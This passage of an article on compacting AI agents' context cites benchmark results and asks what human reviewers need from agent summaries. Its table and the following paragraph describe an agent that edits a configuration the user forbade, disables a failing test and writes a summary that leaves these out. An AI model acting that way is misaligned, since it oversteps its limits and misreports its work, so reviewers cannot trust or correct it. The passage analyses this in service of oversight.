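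Summarizing can also organize a messy search. One *CompAct-Bench* run contained 145 rounds of searching and about 700,000 characters, mostly unhelpful search results. The agent found the answer with eleven of the twelve summaries, taking a median of 14 actions, compared with the 49 needed in the original run. One summary identified two relevant search results that the agent had seen but never opened.

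The loss is also smaller when agents have time to recover. In Min and Chen's AppWorld test, where GPT-5.6 Luna could take up to 50 steps, compaction lowered its average success from 84.1% to 76.8%. That is far less than the drop in *CompAct-Bench*, but the average run grew from 12.1 steps to 18.6. Much of the damage from a poor summary may therefore be extra steps rather than failed tasks.

### What applies to human reviewers

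The facts an agent needs to continue its work only partly overlap with the facts a reviewer needs to judge that work, as the earlier 60-step example shows.

| Fact in the log | For an agent continuing the work | For an engineer reviewing it |
|---|---|---|
| Two earlier fixes failed | Important, because it might try them again | Background |
| The agent edited a configuration that the user had told it not to change | Often unnecessary for finishing the repair | Could reverse the decision |
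| It disabled a failing test | Unnecessary unless the test has to pass | Could reverse the decision |
| It ran one of 14 test files | Shows what to run next | Could reverse the decision |

An agent could therefore finish the repair from a summary that omits the forbidden edit. If the benchmark only checks whether the parser works, that summary would count as a success. Good results after compaction are not evidence that a reviewer can rely on the summary.

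Failure rates for summaries that agents write for themselves don't carry over to reports written for people. A coding agent with a poor summary can reread the files or get an error message that exposes the gap, but an engineer who reads only the report gets no such warning. Source-based deletion could make a report worse, because it tends to remove the list of unfinished work that a reviewer needs.

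The evidence on status is more useful, because people also need to know whether the agent confirmed a result, suspected it or ruled it out, and which statements come from tool outputs. A team could test its reports much as these studies test compaction, by having some engineers decide whether to accept a change after reading the report and others after reading the full log. Frequent disagreement between the two groups would suggest that the reports leave out or distort something that affects the decision. None of the four studies tested this with people.
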